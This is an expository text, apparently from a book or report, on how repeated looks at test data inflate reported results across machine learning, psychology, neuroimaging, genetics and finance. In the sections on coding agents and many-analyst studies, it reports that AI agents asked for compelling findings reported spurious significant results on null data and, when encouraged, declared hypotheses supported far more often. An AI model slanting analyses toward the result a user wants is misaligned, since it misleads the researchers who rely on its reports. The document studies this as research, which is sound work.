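The tree counts every model the researcher might have reached, including very unlikely ones. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, instead measure how strongly her choice depends on the chance errors in the scores. For accuracy on n test items, their result is

average inflation ≤ √( I / (2n) )

Here I is the mutual information between the scores and her choice of model. It measures how much an outsider would learn about the chance errors by hearing which model she picked. If she would have picked the same model whatever the scores, I is zero. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit (the information in a fair coin toss) equals ln 2, or about 0.69.

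The proof considers each model only on the test sets that would lead the researcher to choose it. Suppose the model's scores on those test sets average Δ above its true accuracy. An outsider who hears that she chose this model should raise his estimate of its score by Δ, and a shift of that size requires at least 2nΔ² units of information. Averaging over the models gives I ≥ 2n × (average of Δ²). The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the inflation, which is the average of Δ, is at most √(I / (2n)).

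If a researcher picks the best of k equally good, independent models, each is equally likely to be picked and I is ln k. The limit becomes √(ln k / (2n)), which equals the earlier formula, standard error × √(2 ln k), when the models' true accuracy is 50%. If one model is much better than the rest, the choice is predictable, so I is small, and both the limit and the inflation fall.

A choice can also depend heavily on the data without causing any inflation. In another of their examples, a biologist selects the marker that varies most between samples and then reports its average. With normally distributed data, the variance of a sample is independent of the error in its average, so this selection does not inflate the reported average.

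The total information gained from repeated looks at a test set is at most the sum of what each look can reveal. On a test set of 1,000 items, a full score has 1,001 possible values and can carry at most about 10 bits, while an answer of "better" or "worse" carries at most one bit. After 10 looks, the average inflation cannot exceed 18.6 points for a person who uses full scores, or 5.9 points for one who learns only "better" or "worse". The second person would need 100 looks to reach a limit of 18.6 points. Someone who sees full scores but reacts only to whether each one beat the last has the same limits as the second person, because the rest of the score never affects her choice.

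Limiting answers to one bit does not by itself prevent overfitting. Hardt's vote uses only whether each list scored above 50%, so a contestant could carry it out without seeing any scores. How much an answer reveals depends on what each score is compared with. If a researcher tests 100 equally good, independent models in turn and asks each time whether the new one is the best so far, the answers become more and more predictable. The last model has a 1% chance of beating all the others, so the answer about it carries only 0.08 bits on average. All the answers together carry about 21 bits, which lowers the limit on inflation with 1,000 items from 18.6 points to 8.5. Blum and Hardt's scoring method relies on this kind of comparison.

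The actual inflation may be far below the limit. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses one result only to choose which of several unrelated results to report, as she might use a random number. Her choice reveals a lot about the first result, so I is large, but the result she reports is not inflated.

### Researchers who are not trying to exploit the scores

Although no one who wants a useful model would submit random guesses, some ordinary practices resemble the vote. They can inflate scores whether or not the researcher intends it. Hardt and Recht compare the vote to ensembling, a common technique in which researchers combine the predictions of several models. A researcher who trains 50 models and combines those with the best test scores is following Hardt's last two steps, but her models are much better than random lists and probably share many mistakes.

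Russo and Zou give an example that could arise in other fields. An analyst measures several traits in a group of people and combines them into one index, weighting each trait in proportion to its observed average. Suppose she measures 100 independent traits in 1,000 people, and every true average is zero. The trait with the highest average will appear to be about 0.08 standard deviations above zero, while the index will appear to be 0.32 above. The analyst might honestly believe she had given more weight to the traits that mattered.

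On large test sets, serious overfitting seems to take more deliberate effort. Feldman and colleagues tried to inflate scores on ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using a test set of 50,000 images. Their best method took a good existing model and used the scores to choose between its first and second guesses for each photograph. It gained about three points with 5,000 looks at the test score. The researchers thought a well-intentioned person was less likely to do something so elaborate by accident. Blum and Hardt also examined a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public labels. The 50 leading entries generally showed no inflation, doing slightly worse on the public labels than on the final ones.

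The √(k / n) rate is therefore a poor estimate of a typical researcher's inflation. But it means she can't just count how many times she checked the scores and apply the fixed-list guarantee, unless she has reason to think the scores had little influence on what she tried.

Zrnic and Hardt looked for conditions between these extremes. They represent everything a researcher carries forward from earlier results as a state, and they limit how that state can change. In one version, old results lose influence at a steady rate. If they keep 90% of their influence from each round to the next, and a suitable algorithm supplies the answers, the error is at most about √(22 × log k / n). The factor of 22 does not depend on the number of looks. In the other version, early results have a lasting influence and later ones matter less and less, and the error again grows slowly with the number of looks. Hardt's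 vote fits neither version because it gives equal weight to the first list and the last.

Zrnic and Hardt based these conditions on known human biases toward recent information and first impressions. It is less clear that the influence of earlier scores fades in a research project as it does in a person's memory. A researcher may forget why she changed a setting six months ago, but if the change is still in her code, the score that led to it still affects every model she tests.

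## Choices researchers make without counting them as trials

The usual formulas for inflation depend on k, the number of models a researcher tried, which someone who searches by hand rarely knows. The leaf researcher remembers switching to a larger network, because that felt like an experiment, but she may not remember deciding that a few photographs were too blurred to use. She can't recover the count from her final code either, since it contains only the options she kept. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) call a choice a "silent decision" if it appears in an analyst's code but not in the written account of the work.

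Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called the room for such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Several options are often defensible, so a researcher can pick the one with the best result and sincerely believe her reasons for it.

### From the first exclusion to the last run

A project begins with decisions about which data to use. Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 psychology articles to see how researchers discarded implausible reaction times. Some dropped the fastest 2.5% of responses, while others dropped anything below a cutoff of between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Cutoffs for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher could defend whichever one gave her the result she hoped for.

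Excluding data can raise a score even if nobody compares several exclusion rules. Suppose one of the leaf researcher's models gets 320 of the 400 test photographs right. She looks through the 80 mistakes, finds eight photographs that are too blurred for anyone to judge, and removes them. The score rises from 80% to 81.6%. The model probably guessed right on some other blurred photographs, but those stay in the test set because she had no reason to check its correct answers.

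When separate teams analyze the same data, many of the differences between their results come from how they prepared and cleaned it, according to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026). Yet preprocessing, such as cropping images, filling in missing values or merging categories, feels to researchers like preparation rather than analysis.

The researcher also has to choose a metric. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that no single standard exists for deciding whether a language model passes a benchmark, and that the choice of standard has a big effect on how well the model does. Researchers can have good reasons to depart from the usual metric. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) explain in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that they scored a grammar benchmark by accuracy instead of its official measure so that one metric would apply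 to all five of their data sets. If a paper gives no reason, a reader can't tell whether the researcher chose the metric before or after seeing the scores.

Most papers compare a new model with a baseline, an existing method it is meant to beat. A researcher may spend weeks tuning her own model but run the baseline once with its default settings. Picking the best of her many scores inflates her result but not the baseline's. The extra tuning may also bring real improvements that the baseline would have gained from tuning too. Fregonara and colleagues cite a study in which a baseline outperformed several specialized methods after researchers tuned just three of its settings. In their own experiments, tuning on the test set gave a model an unfair advantage over rivals tuned on separate validation data, but the ranking barely changed when they tuned every model the same way.

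Training a neural network usually involves random numbers, which a "seed" determines, so the same design can score differently with different seeds. Reporting only the best of five runs is the same as picking the best of five models, even though rerunning with a new seed feels like repeating a measurement. Similar choices can be built into the code. Fregonara and colleagues point to an official example program for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, which checks the model on held-out data after every pass through the training set and keeps the best version. The developers of the language model RoBERTa selected saved versions in this way and reported results on the data they had used to select them.

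Finally, the researcher decides when to stop. Suppose the leaf researcher had planned to keep testing versions until one reached 82%. If every version has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, each has about a one in six chance of reaching 82% on 400 photographs. The chance that at least one of ten will do so is over 80%. If the first version happened to reach 82%, she would stop there and could truthfully report that she had tested only one model.

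### The false-positive rate for each added freedom

Simmons and colleagues simulated how such choices affect the rate of false positives in a simple psychology experiment that compares two groups. A false positive is a statistically significant result when there is no real effect. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, it should happen 5% of the time. For each situation, they generated 15,000 samples of pure noise, normally starting with 20 people per group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

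| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% |
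| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

The rate rises quickly because the options multiply. On a simple count, the four freedoms allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses of one experiment. Most of these overlap heavily, but the 60.7% rate is still about what 18 independent tests would produce, since 1 − 0.95^18 is 0.60.

Frequent checking alone can produce many false positives. When there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after each additional person per group and gives up at 50 will still find a significant effect 22% of the time. Simmons and coauthors cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to looking at their results so far to decide when to stop collecting data. Many of the coauthors' colleagues thought the practice was nearly harmless.

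They also ran a real experiment to show that these freedoms can support an absurd conclusion. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the researchers found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040), although a song cannot change when someone was born. The initial description of the experiment was true but left out the freedoms the researchers had used.

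The 60.7% figure applies to someone who uses all four freedoms and accepts any significant result. It does not estimate the share of published findings that are false, which also depends on how many researchers behave this way and how often their hypotheses are true.

### One analysis can be enough

In those simulations, the researcher may run many tests and report one that worked. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, call this "fishing" and doubt that most researchers do it. They think a researcher more often runs a single reasonable test, but would have run a different one that seemed just as reasonable if the data had been different. They argue that this also makes her p-value invalid, even if she had her hypothesis from the start.

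In one of their examples, a researcher studies whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a math test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. Suppose she plots the results and sees the expected pattern among men but not women. She believes men are more ideological, so she runs a significance test on the men's results. If she had seen the pattern among women, she would have reasoned that women are more sensitive to context and tested their results instead.

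If she always tests the sex with the stronger pattern, her false positive rate nearly doubles. When there is no real effect, each sex has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. She reports a significant result whenever at least one of them does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Her error rate is the same as if she had run both tests and reported the better one, even though she ran only one and never saw a second p-value. If she had picked the men because more men took part, the rate would have stayed at 5%, because the size of a group is unrelated to the luck in its results.

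Gelman and Loken applied the argument to a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts. The study combined the two colors, but a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fit the theory. It defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared those days with all others. Another fertility paper, published in the same journal the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest.

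Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken accepted this but answered that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical tests. The comparison between the two papers partly supports Gelman and Loken. It shows that researchers in the field could defend different choices of days, but it can't show that Beall and Tracy would have changed theirs if the data had come out differently.

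### Can anyone list the analyses that nobody ran?

Gelman and Loken argued that anyone who uses p-values has to consider analyses the researchers would have run on other data sets, because a p-value describes what would happen with other data sets. They acknowledged that it may seem unfair to criticize a paper for hypothetical analyses. In a 2016 comment, *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman made a similar criticism of the American Statistical Association's statement that readers need to know how many analyses the researchers conducted. He thought readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have conducted with different data.

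A more practical objection is that nobody can supply this information. A researcher can't reliably say what she would have done with results she never saw, and a critic can keep inventing alternatives. This is a problem for any correction that depends on the number of tests, such as an adjusted significance threshold. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) treats the hypothetical paths as additional tests and considers such a threshold as one possible remedy, along with preregistration, a dated public plan. But the objection doesn't make the original p-value valid. In the math test example, the false-positive rate is 9.75% whether or not anyone writes down the test that the researcher didn't run.

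For AI agents that write and run their own analysis code, it is possible to find out. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, let an agent choose an analysis, then reset it and gave it random subsets of the data to see when it would choose the same analysis again. They estimate a ratio:

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the reported one) / (overall chance of choosing it)

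If there is no real effect, an analysis fixed in advance has probability p of giving a p-value of p or lower. By Bayes's rule, that probability is λ × p among the occasions when the researcher chooses this analysis, so λ × p is the corrected p-value. In the math test example, the researcher chooses the analysis of men half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. So λ is 0.975 / 0.5 = 1.95, and a reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, the same answer as before. This correction can be calculated without listing the other analyses, using only how often she would have chosen this one.

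When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four leading agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, the agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. The correction reduced the rate to nearly 5%. On real data, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, kept choosing the same analysis of a well-known minimum wage data set. Forking paths are therefore a real source of error for some analysts, while others may stick to one analysis whatever the data look like, as researchers often say they do. Human researchers can't be tested this way to see which group they belong to, because they can't be reset between attempts.

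### Many teams with the same data

A partial substitute is to give the same data to many people. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

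The soccer question could have been unusually open to interpretation, so Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each of a sample of 100 published studies. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate. The average effect fell from 0.73 standard deviations to 0.49. Aczel and colleagues could not tell whether the original researchers had leaned toward large effects, the new analysts toward small ones, or both.

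Such disagreements are hard to trace to particular decisions. In another project, 73 teams studied the same question about immigration. Balaji and colleagues report that the decisions the organizers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. A list of decisions compiled from published methods would probably miss many that matter.

These studies show how much reasonable choices can change a result, but not whether people choose according to the result they want. Bertran and colleagues could vary that motive directly because their analysts were AI agents. In about 5,000 runs on three data sets, they told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and strongly encouraged others to look for support. The encouraged agents declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data set, even after an AI auditor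 had removed invalid analyses. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible had a much smaller effect. Encouraging agents to look for support doesn't always work. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a similar instruction barely changed two agents' estimates, though it changed one agent's verdict on the hypothesis.

### Rewording a prompt

People who work with language models can change the prompt (the written instructions) as often as they like. Silver (2026), in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, tested whether readers could tell how much someone had done this. Using GPT-4.1 and 10 planning problems in a formal language, he reworded one prompt until the model solved 80% of the problems and another until it solved only 30%. He then published both prompts and asked readers to guess which was which.

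One prompt calls the model an AI planner, asks it to reason step by step and shows the output format with a short example. The other asks it to imagine narrating a story in which each action unfolds, then to summarize the plan. According to a footnote, the first prompt got 30% and the second got 80%, although both look harmless and most people would probably expect the first to do better.

Silver showed that a published prompt may give no sign of the search behind it, but 10 problems are too few to show that the story prompt is much better. If every wording had a true success rate of 55%, and attempts at the problems were independent, a given wording would have about a 10% chance of solving eight or more problems and about the same chance of solving three or fewer. Someone who tried 10 or so wordings to get a high score and another 10 or so to get a low one could easily find both by luck.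 Silver doesn't say how many wordings he tried.

When a program rewrites the prompts, it is easier to measure how much of the gain is real. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 automatically edited prompts raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the examples that guided the editing and 5.2 points on separate test examples, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over to the test examples. Published prompts do not always inflate a model's score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared reported scores for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search, with the scores from many alternative prompts. Some reported scores were near the top of the range and others near the bottom.

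*Questionable practices in machine learning*, a 2024 catalogue by Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, includes changing a model after seeing its test score. In a passage that Beckham quotes in *paper thoughts*, they mention the term "over-hyping" for this kind of repeated tuning, which biases results even if every round uses cross-validation correctly. Beckham blames the way reviewers reward high numbers. A researcher can keep improving a validation score by searching harder, but she can't do this with a test score that she looks at only once. He thinks many researchers therefore treat the validation and test sets as one.

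### Choosing a model and prompt to label data

Prompts can also affect scientific conclusions. Social scientists use language models to label large text collections, for example by marking each sentence in a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether the labels differ between parties. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 such labeling tasks from published research with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and counted a conclusion as wrong if it disagreed with the one from human labels.

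Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive in 94.4% of cases. Where the labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. With only the seven best models to choose from, at least one combination still produced a false positive in 69.7% of cases.

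These figures describe what a dishonest or very persistent researcher could achieve with at least 90 combinations to choose from. Baumann and colleagues also estimated the risk for someone who picks one reasonable combination without looking at the result. The conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest, averaging the risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist with the risk of missing or reversing a real one. This is labeling error rather than manual overfitting, because nobody has selected anything, but it makes selection easy. A researcher who dislikes her first result has a good chance of getting a different one by changing the model or the wording. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are well behind those available in late 2026. Larger models made fewer errors in the study, so current ones may do better.

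### When a whole field shares a test set

Selection can inflate scores even if every researcher looks at the test set only once. Suppose 100 groups take turns testing one new method each on the same 1,000 items. All the methods have a true accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently, and journals publish a result only if it beats the current record. On average, the final record will be 3.2 percentage points above the true accuracy, the same as if one researcher had tested all 100 methods and reported the best score.

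Little of this is visible in the published papers. The first group sets a record automatically, the second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of setting a new record, and so on. The expected number of records among 100 groups is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. A reader would find about five papers, each describing one model, one look at the test set and an improvement on the previous paper. The other 95 or so attempts would go uncounted. Langford's "overfitting by review" describes the same selection at a single conference.

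This inflation is smaller when the models make many of the same mistakes or truly differ in quality, as it is for a single researcher. But each group usually tries more than one version, and new methods build on the published winners, so later choices also depend on earlier results.

A shared test set can also spread the habit of tuning on it. Some benchmark organizers keep the official test labels secret, and Fregonara and colleagues describe how researchers then use the same public validation data both to tune their models and to report results. A newcomer who tunes on separate data has to compare her score with published scores from models tuned on the validation data, and may find it hard to publish an equally good method unless she does the same.

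## Measured inflation in small and noisy data

The leaf researcher had 400 test photographs, and her score was two points too high. Medical researchers often have fewer examples, because they have to recruit, test and diagnose a patient for each one. With 100 patients and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 4.3 points, and the highest-scoring of 10 equally good, independent models will score an average of 6.7 points above its true accuracy.

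Researchers in brain imaging and genetics have measured inflation larger than this, and something similar happens in finance. Many of the experiments use data with no real pattern, made by scrambling the correct answers or generating random numbers. No model can truly beat chance on such data, so distribution shift can't explain a gap between the reported score and the true one. These experiments show how much a procedure can inflate a score, but not how many researchers use it.

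### Brain scans with scrambled labels

Cross-validation lets a researcher test on every patient, but it can't make up for having few of them. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared cross-validated scores with the same models' accuracy on 10,000 new examples. In simulations with 100 examples, 90% of the scores fell within about 10 percentage points either side of that accuracy. The range would be seven points either side if the only source of error were chance variation in 100 independent test items. Cross-validation adds error because the training data are a small sample too. Real brain scans of the same person also resemble one another, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent examples.

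Researchers often estimate the error from how much the score varies from one part of the data to another. This underestimates the error, because the training sets overlap and the scores are not independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, the resulting error bars were at most about 70% as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) reports the same problem in simulations adapted to models that predict the biological activity of chemicals.

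Varoquaux then tested how much ordinary choices could change a score within this margin. He used scans of a volunteer looking at pictures of faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other session so that the scans should not predict the labels. He tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, number of voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) and amount of smoothing.

| Scanning sessions used | True accuracy | Highest score |
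| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 50% | 52% |
| 6 | 50% | 57% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |

A program ran all the combinations, but a researcher could have tried any of them by hand and defended it in a paper. Selection among them explains only part of the 21-point error with four sessions. The average score differed between the first four sessions and the last four, so some of the luck affected every combination. Even a researcher who had chosen one method in advance could have got a misleading result.

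Powell, Hosseini and colleagues, in *I Tried a Bunch of Things*, separated selection from this shared luck by testing each winner on other people's data. They wanted to show that cross-validation does not prevent inflation from repeated tuning, which they named "over-hyping". They used EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from 24 people who had watched streams of letters containing one or two digits. The models had to tell from the recordings how many digits had appeared. The researchers shuffled the correct answers, then used 12 people's recordings to choose a model and left the other 12 untouched.

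A program tried 40 configurations (four kinds of classifier with 10 settings each) and kept the one with the best cross-validated score. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random example from one group than to a random example from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The winners averaged 0.516 on the data used to choose them and 0.500 on the untouched data.

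This gain is small partly because the configurations were so similar. Judging by the spread of the untouched scores, it is roughly what the best of five independent models would gain. But the AUC was averaged over many moments in the recording, and the result could look much more impressive at some of them. In one run, which the researchers picked by hand as an illustration, the winning model seemed to detect the digits for a substantial time after they appeared, and the effect was statistically significant. Someone studying memory might have considered it a discovery. The same configuration produced no significant effect in the untouched data.

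In a second experiment, the program made gradual adjustments, more as a person would. In each of 400 rounds, it tried 10 variants of the weights given to 64 frequency bands in the recordings, then started the next round from the best one. The final score was statistically significant on the data used for tuning in all 16 repetitions, but on untouched data in only one, which is about what chance would produce at a 5% threshold. Few people would try 4,000 variants by hand, so the experiment is better evidence that cross-validation fails to stop over-hyping than of how much a typical researcher's score would be inflated.

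Powell and colleagues believed over-hyping was fairly widespread in neuroscience. In an informal survey of published work, they rarely found suitable precautions documented. The survey doesn't establish how often over-hyping occurs, because papers usually leave out the settings that researchers tried and discarded.

### Circular analysis and the selection of genes

Double dipping, a related mistake that is easier for a reader to spot, is using the same data both to select something and to analyze what was selected. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. For example, a researcher might find the voxels that respond most strongly to a task and then report their average response in the same scans. Suppose she measures 10,000 voxels, none of which truly responds, and selects the highest 100. If the errors are independent, the average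 of those 100 will be about 2.7 standard errors above zero. In a second set of scans, the average for the same voxels would be close to zero.

Double dipping takes only one round of selection, as in Freedman's experiment with noise. Readers can often spot it in a paper's methods section, because the researcher has to explain how she chose the voxels.

Geneticists encountered the same problem when they began measuring the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples. To build a simple classifier, a researcher might first pick the few genes whose activity differs most between healthy and diseased tissue. If she uses all the samples to pick these genes and only then starts cross-validation, she will test the classifier on samples she already used to choose its genes. This is leakage, meaning that information from the held-out samples has reached the model during training.

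Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined two published data sets on which rules using only a few genes had a cross-validated error of zero. When they repeated the gene selection in every round, using only the training samples, the error was no longer zero. A program normally selects the genes, but a person decides whether to run that selection inside or outside the cross-validation. Running it outside is a mistake the researcher makes once, without needing to look at any scores, so this is not manual overfitting in the strict sense.

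Suppose a researcher compares 20 healthy and 20 diseased samples across 6,000 genes whose activity is pure noise with a standard deviation of one. For each gene, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32. The 10 genes that differ most will appear to differ by about 1.1 on average, and the researcher could easily mistake them for genes with a true difference of one.

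Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used data of the same size. They avoided the gene selection mistake and measured the bias that arises when a researcher only tunes a classifier's settings by cross-validation and reports the best result. They generated at least 1,000 data sets of pure noise for each of two methods, one with a single setting to tune and the other with two. They used a program to try the settings and measured the true error on 20,000 new samples.

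| Settings tuned | Average reported error | True error | Data sets with reported error below 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 37.8% | 50% | 18.5% |
| Two | 41.7% | 50% | 22.2% |

The reported accuracy was therefore 12.2 points too high for one method and 8.3 points too high for the other. Varma and Simon removed this inflation by repeating the tuning within each round of an outer cross-validation. Cawley and Talbot's largest difference was only 1.19 points, but their benchmarks contained real patterns and had more examples.

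Some published work had gone further than these simulations. According to Varma and Simon, the researchers who introduced the method with one setting chose its value using both the cross-validated error and the test error, which made the test set part of training. The researchers who developed a more elaborate version of the second method reported only the lowest cross-validated error they found and did not test on separate data. Neither group reported a true error on independent samples, so the size of any inflation in their results is unknown.

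### A contest to diagnose autism

A contest held in 2018 provides more direct evidence about people. The contest, described by Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022) in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, tested whether brain scans could reveal autism. Some researchers had reported accuracies above 95%, in one case using only 50 autistic patients and 42 other people. Traut and colleagues collected scans of 2,117 people, gave contestants the scans and diagnoses for 1,150, and kept the other 967 private.

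The contest attracted 589 submissions from 61 teams. While they worked, contestants saw their cross-validated scores on the public data. Each then chose a final entry, which the organizers scored on the private data to decide the prizes. Contestants therefore had good reason not to trust the public scores too much.

The contest's final entries with a public AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 did about as well on the private data, but those above 0.8 did not keep their advantage. As the contest went on, public scores mostly rose without a comparable rise in private ones. Traut and colleagues thought this was probably because contestants had chosen methods and settings to improve the public score. Deep learning models' scores dropped the most between the public and private data, while many simpler methods scored similarly on both.

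Most of the real progress came from one simple change. The organizers' starter program divided the brain into 39 regions to analyze its activity, and switching to a map with 249 regions raised the program's AUC from 0.716 to 0.790. The best entry in the contest reached 0.799, less than 0.01 higher. The standard error of an AUC with this many people is about 0.015, so once a contestant had changed the map, further changes that seemed to help were likely to have done so by luck.

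The organizers found 56 people in both the public and private data and removed them before this analysis. This leakage would have tended to make the private scores too high, hiding some of the inflation rather than causing it.

Distribution shift is harder to rule out. In the private data, the autistic people were on average six years younger than the others, while in the public data the two groups had almost the same average age. People from one Paris hospital also made up a larger share of the private data, although the leading models did slightly better on them than on the rest. If the shift had made diagnosis harder for every model, the models with modest public scores should have done worse on the private data too. They didn't, but complex models may be more sensitive to such differences, so shift could explain part of their larger drops.

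A later test did show a clear effect of shift. A combination of the 10 best models had an AUC of 0.80 on the private data but 0.72 on scans from a separate European project. The organizers had picked those models by their private scores, which would inflate the first figure slightly. But the standard error was 0.015, so this can't explain most of the gap. Traut and colleagues suspected that differences in IQ between the groups caused the drop. The models kept roughly the same ranking, as they would if the new data were harder for all of them.

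### Trading strategies that worked in the past

An investor can backtest a trading strategy by simulating how it would have performed on past prices. Investors often score a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns, expressed per year. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how high the ratio will appear if someone tries k such strategies and keeps the best.

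Several years of daily prices look like plenty of data, but they say little about a strategy's average return. With about 250 trading days a year, the Sharpe ratio of daily returns over y years has a standard error of about 1/√(250y) when the true ratio is zero. Converting it to an annual figure multiplies both the ratio and its error by √250, which leaves a standard error of 1/√y. Recording prices every minute would give the same result. The number of years takes the place of the number of test items, and

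average best Sharpe ratio ≤ √( 2 ln k / y )

This is the best-of-k formula again, and it again somewhat overstates the actual average. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the best of 10 independent strategies without skill will have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 on one year of data. Reaching a ratio of 1 takes only seven strategies with two years of data, or 45 with five years. A rule with seven on-off options has 128 versions. Since analysts almost never report how many versions they tried, Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can judge how overfitted a published backtest is. A later correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, is based on the same calculation.

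They also let a program search for a monthly trading rule in about four years of random prices. It tried 8,800 combinations of the day to buy or sell, how long to hold the investment, when to cut losses and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that didn't account for the search gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero. For 8,800 independent rules, the formula would give an average best ratio of up to 2.1, but many of these rules made nearly the same trades.

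Choosing the best backtest doesn't make future returns worse when prices are random, but Bailey and colleagues showed that it can when performance tends to reverse. In one simulation, they adjusted each series of returns to have the same overall average, so a good first half had to be followed by a bad second half. The strategies with the best backtests then lost the most money. Bailey and colleagues argue that many market conditions, such as too many investors copying a profitable strategy, have a similar effect. The simulation does not measure how common these reversals are.

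In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016) studied 215 strategies that firms had promoted to investors. The Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73% from backtest to live trading. Overfitting probably contributed, since firms have little reason to promote a strategy with a poor backtest. But distribution shift could also account for much of the fall, because markets change and investors who copy a strategy can use up its profits. The comparison also doesn't separate choices made by people from searches run by programs.

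In their 2016 study, *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki and colleagues had some information about how much searching users had done. They compared backtests with at least six months of later performance for 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, an online platform for designing trading algorithms. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later ratio. However, over six months the ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a backtest that searching had not inflated would predict it poorly.

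The study's more informative result was that strategies fell further short of their backtests when users had backtested them more often. Noise in the later returns would not produce that pattern, and neither would shift alone, unless it happened to affect the heavily tested strategies more. But users may have run more backtests on weak or complicated ideas, so the study does not prove that the extra backtests caused the whole difference.

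### Many measurements, few independent examples

In all these fields, a data set can contain many measurements from few people. A brain scan contains thousands of voxels and a tissue sample provides thousands of gene measurements, but the standard error of a model's score depends mainly on the number of people. The extra measurements give researchers more ways to build a model without making its score more reliable. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* reviews attempts to predict which high-risk people will develop psychosis. It describes machine learning studies with 19 to 274 high-risk people and often more than 100 measurements per person. The reported accuracies were between 80% and 91%, but only one study tested its model on a separate group of patients, so readers can't tell how accurate most of these models would be on new patients.

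The real differences between methods are often small too, as they were among the good entries in the autism contest. Larger samples would help, but researchers can't easily recruit thousands more patients, and an investor who wants 10 more years of recent prices has to wait for them.

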